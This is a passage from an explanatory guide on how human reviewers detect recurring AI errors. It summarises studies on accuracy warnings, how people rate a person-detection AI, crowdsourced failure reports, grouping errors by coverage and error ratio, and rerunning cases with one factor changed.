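People who struggle to learn the conditions could instead be told what they are. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people, who each labelled 30 hotel reviews as real or fake, or identified what was in 30 satellite or bird photographs. Some worked alone, some saw the answers of a simulated AI said to be 90% accurate, and others saw those answers plus a warning on ten of the items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". The AI was right on 95% of the ordinary items, but on only 40% or 20% of the items in the two types that carried warnings.

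For reviews and birds, people who had the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people who worked alone, but not significantly more accurate than people who had the AI without warnings. The evidence for the warnings themselves is therefore limited, although with only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. The warnings made no difference to overall accuracy on satellite images, which people could already identify about 90% of the time.

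The warnings helped most with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they followed its mistakes. The warning removed that disadvantage. For hotel reviews, warnings did not help people with the reviews that had them. This is a little surprising because there were only two possible answers, so someone who knew that the AI was right 20% of the time could have been right 80% of the time by always choosing the opposite answer.

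People also relied more on the AI for items without a warning, and this effect was more consistent. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that knowing the errors were confined to a few groups made the AI seem more dependable elsewhere. A conditional explanation can therefore prevent the unnecessary distrust caused by calling the whole system unreliable. However, the warnings did not change how much people said they trusted the AI.

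*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an earlier attempt to teach people where a language model fails. That attempt had not improved the accuracy of people working with the model. In the paper's own user study, teaching helped people predict when the model would be wrong, but again did not improve the joint accuracy of the people and the model. Someone may know that a model is bad at a certain kind of algebra and still be unable to solve the problem herself. Predicting the failure is still useful to an overseer who can pass the case to somebody able to solve it.

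Explaining how a system works is different from explaining when it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Those who had read how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable than those who had read what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Understanding the assistant may have made them more comfortable with it and less careful. This is one reason to test people and AI together, both when the AI performs well and when it performs badly, as Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) recommends.

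### What reviewers react to

Reviewers also need to give weight to the features of an error that show whether it will recur. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, ran three experiments on this, each with 33 people who were not railway or AI experts. Participants watched sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it detected. They rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100 and explained their rating.

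In the first experiment, participants gave the AI an average score of 95 when it found everyone. Missing someone who was relatively hard to see lowered the average by about 30 points, to 66, and missing someone in plain sight lowered it by about 12 more. Even when the AI missed the people who were hardest to spot, its score fell by 25 points. Participants therefore made some allowance for difficulty, but much less than one might expect.

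Danger made a larger difference. When the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks just ahead of the train, the average was 36, compared with 82 when the person was far away and off the tracks. Yet participants had watched a video explaining that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. Missing a person on the tracks is more worrying, but the person's position is little evidence of why the AI missed them. If an AI can't recognise people who are crouching, it may miss a distant person beside the tracks today and one in front of the train tomorrow. A reviewer who scores the distant miss generously could overlook a flaw that later causes a death.

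Participants also gave little weight to how long an error lasted. The table shows their average ratings by the number of images in which the AI missed somebody.

| Images with a miss | Person hard to see | Person easy to see |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73 | 64 |
| 3 | 66 | 45 |
| 4–9 | 64 | 49 |
| 10 | 61 | 54 |

The rating fell when the system missed a person in three images instead of two, but missing the person in all ten did not reliably change it further. A second fault can also be hard to detect from a single rating. In the second experiment, falsely highlighting an object as a person lowered the rating by about 16 points, but in the third, adding the same false alarm to a miss lowered it by only about 6 points more.

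In their written explanations, participants mostly described the sequence in front of them. Only about 1% compared the AI's behavior there with its behavior elsewhere, for example by noting that it had detected smaller people in other images. Müller asked them to rate each sequence, not to look for patterns, so this does not show that they were unable to find a recurring failure. But many real reviews also ask people to rate one output at a time, and people doing that will seldom make the comparisons that reveal a pattern.

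Schoenherr and Thomson (2024), in *When AI Fails, Who Do We Blame?*, asked university students to judge automation failures as an outsider, such as an auditor, would. In two experiments, the students' responsibility ratings for the operator, the developer and the AI added up to more than 100%. Schoenherr and Thomson take this as a sign that the students were not being wholly rational. This is debatable, because an operator who ignored a warning and a developer who released a faulty system could each be fully responsible for the same accident. A total above 100% may even help reviewers find recurring failures, since a reviewer who has blamed the operator can still examine the system.

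The students also preferred different kinds of explanation for the AI's successes and failures. This could be a problem for reviewers, who have to judge both by the same standard to find a condition that leads to failure. If every failed summary came from a faint scan, the scan would look like the cause until someone noticed that the successful summaries came from faint scans too.

### Pooling what users notice

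One person's explanation of an AI's failure can be wrong and still be useful if someone collects it with many others. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues tried this in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports* (2021), using an AI that detected whether people in photographs were wearing glasses with more than 99% accuracy. The researchers showed online workers some of its failures and collected 163 short reports on why they thought it had failed. One worker blamed rimless, reflective glasses.

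Ten AI practitioners then explored the reports with a program called Deblinder, which places similar words near each other on a map. Seven independently suspected that the AI had trouble with glasses that had thin, clear or no rims. Five suspected dark or tinted lenses, and four suspected that something was covering the eyes. Fifty-five reports about a system that writes photo captions showed that it often described standing dogs as holding a frisbee.

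The practitioners all read the same reports, so their agreement shows that the reports had common themes but doesn't establish that those themes were correct. Cabrera and colleagues warn that the reports cover only failures, and that the AI might handle most clear-rimmed glasses well. The workers could also have picked the wrong feature. For example, the real problem might have been that people with clear rims wore their glasses low on the nose.

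Retraining provided a better test. The researchers added about 670 new photographs to the training data, including many of clear glasses and covered faces. At almost every training set size, this improved the AI more than adding a similar number of ordinary photographs of people with and without glasses, though the advantage shrank as the original training set grew. This suggests that the reports had identified real weaknesses, although the experiment did not test each suspected cause separately.

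Users can also search for failures deliberately. In an earlier project, Beat the Machine, researchers asked people to find examples that an AI hate speech detector would misclassify. According to Cabrera and colleagues, people quickly found misclassified websites, but the project did not determine what those websites had in common. Such audits are good at revealing failures, including ones the developer never thought to test for, but they can't show how common the failures are because people choose cases they expect to fail.

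A persistent user can sometimes find the pattern too. *A Practitioner-Accessible Error Taxonomy for the Missing Layer of AI Safety Classification*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how someone using Claude for legal research noticed the same kinds of mistake in predictable circumstances and began to name them. According to the post, reports of such errors get lost in the catch-all category of "hallucination". Like "unreliable", that word gives an engineer no information about when the error happens. The post is one person's account, though, and other users may not see the same patterns.

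Pooling works only if users report errors, and many go unreported for the reasons in the previous section. If users report 1% of the summariser's errors, its vendor will need about 50,000 clauses to get four reports about exceptions. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (2026) discusses a lawsuit which alleges that the American insurer UnitedHealth kept using an algorithm with a 90% error rate to deny care because it expected fewer than 1% of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that human reviewers made all the decisions. Checking a random sample of outputs can detect recurring failures without relying on anyone to report them.

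### Grouping errors by condition

Once a reviewer has a sample that includes both successes and failures, she can sort it by features such as topic, length or scan quality. Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide which groups are worth teaching people about:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Of 1,000 clauses, 20 contain an exception. The summariser gets 8 of these wrong and 12 right, which gives an error ratio of 8/12, or 0.67. It makes roughly 18 errors across all the clauses, so this group has a coverage of about 45%. The group "legal documents" would have a coverage of 100% but an error ratio of only about 0.02, making it too broad to be useful.

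Stringham and colleagues took 4,900 school mathematics problems, each labelled with the skill it tested, and looked for groups of problems that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The later GPT-4o had one, which covered 11.2%. Both models are now old, but the comparison suggests that as a model improves, its remaining errors may be harder to sum up in a few simple warnings. Errors outside these groups could still follow a pattern that the labels did not capture.

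The main limitation of this method is that it needs labels. A firm can't group clauses by whether they contain an exception unless someone has thought to record it. Stringham and colleagues therefore tested whether software could find the known groups without seeing the labels. Asking a language model to describe the failures came close to recovering the groups. The approach from the earlier teaching experiment, which first clustered similar questions, did not. People in that experiment may have learned little because they were taught inaccurate patterns.

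Someone who sorts a few errors in many ways will find some groups that look bad by chance. A pattern found in one sample therefore needs testing on new cases.

### Running the case again with one factor changed

A reviewer who suspects a condition can test it by changing only that condition. Deblinder's users could do this by downloading a photograph of someone with clear glasses, darkening the frames and checking whether the AI now detected them. In a related method called metamorphic testing, software testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check whether it does. CheckList, a tool for testing language models, alters sentences to check whether a model handles basic logic and grammar. In 2023, Cabrera and colleagues noted that many leading language systems still failed such tests, even though developers had known about the problems for years.

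For the summariser, a reviewer could move the exception into a separate sentence and leave the rest of the contract unchanged. As with a reworded request, one correct summary of the new version would prove little. If the original clause fails in 40% of runs, 20 runs of each version should produce about 8 errors with the original and, if the exception was the trigger, almost none with the new version. If the change made no difference, the chance of seeing no errors in 20 runs of the new version would be less than 1 in 10,000.

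She should also repeat the test with other clauses. An overall error rate of 40% could mean that every clause with an exception fails in 40% of runs, or that 40% of these clauses fail every time and the rest never do. In the second case, something besides the exception must matter, and she would have to look for what the failing clauses share.

The other reviewers can test their explanations the same way, by replacing the faint scan with a clear one or removing the six-word limit, and then counting the errors again. Each change has to be as narrow as possible. Moving an exception, for example, also shortens the original sentence, so the reviewer should try shortening the sentence another way before she concludes that the exception caused the errors.
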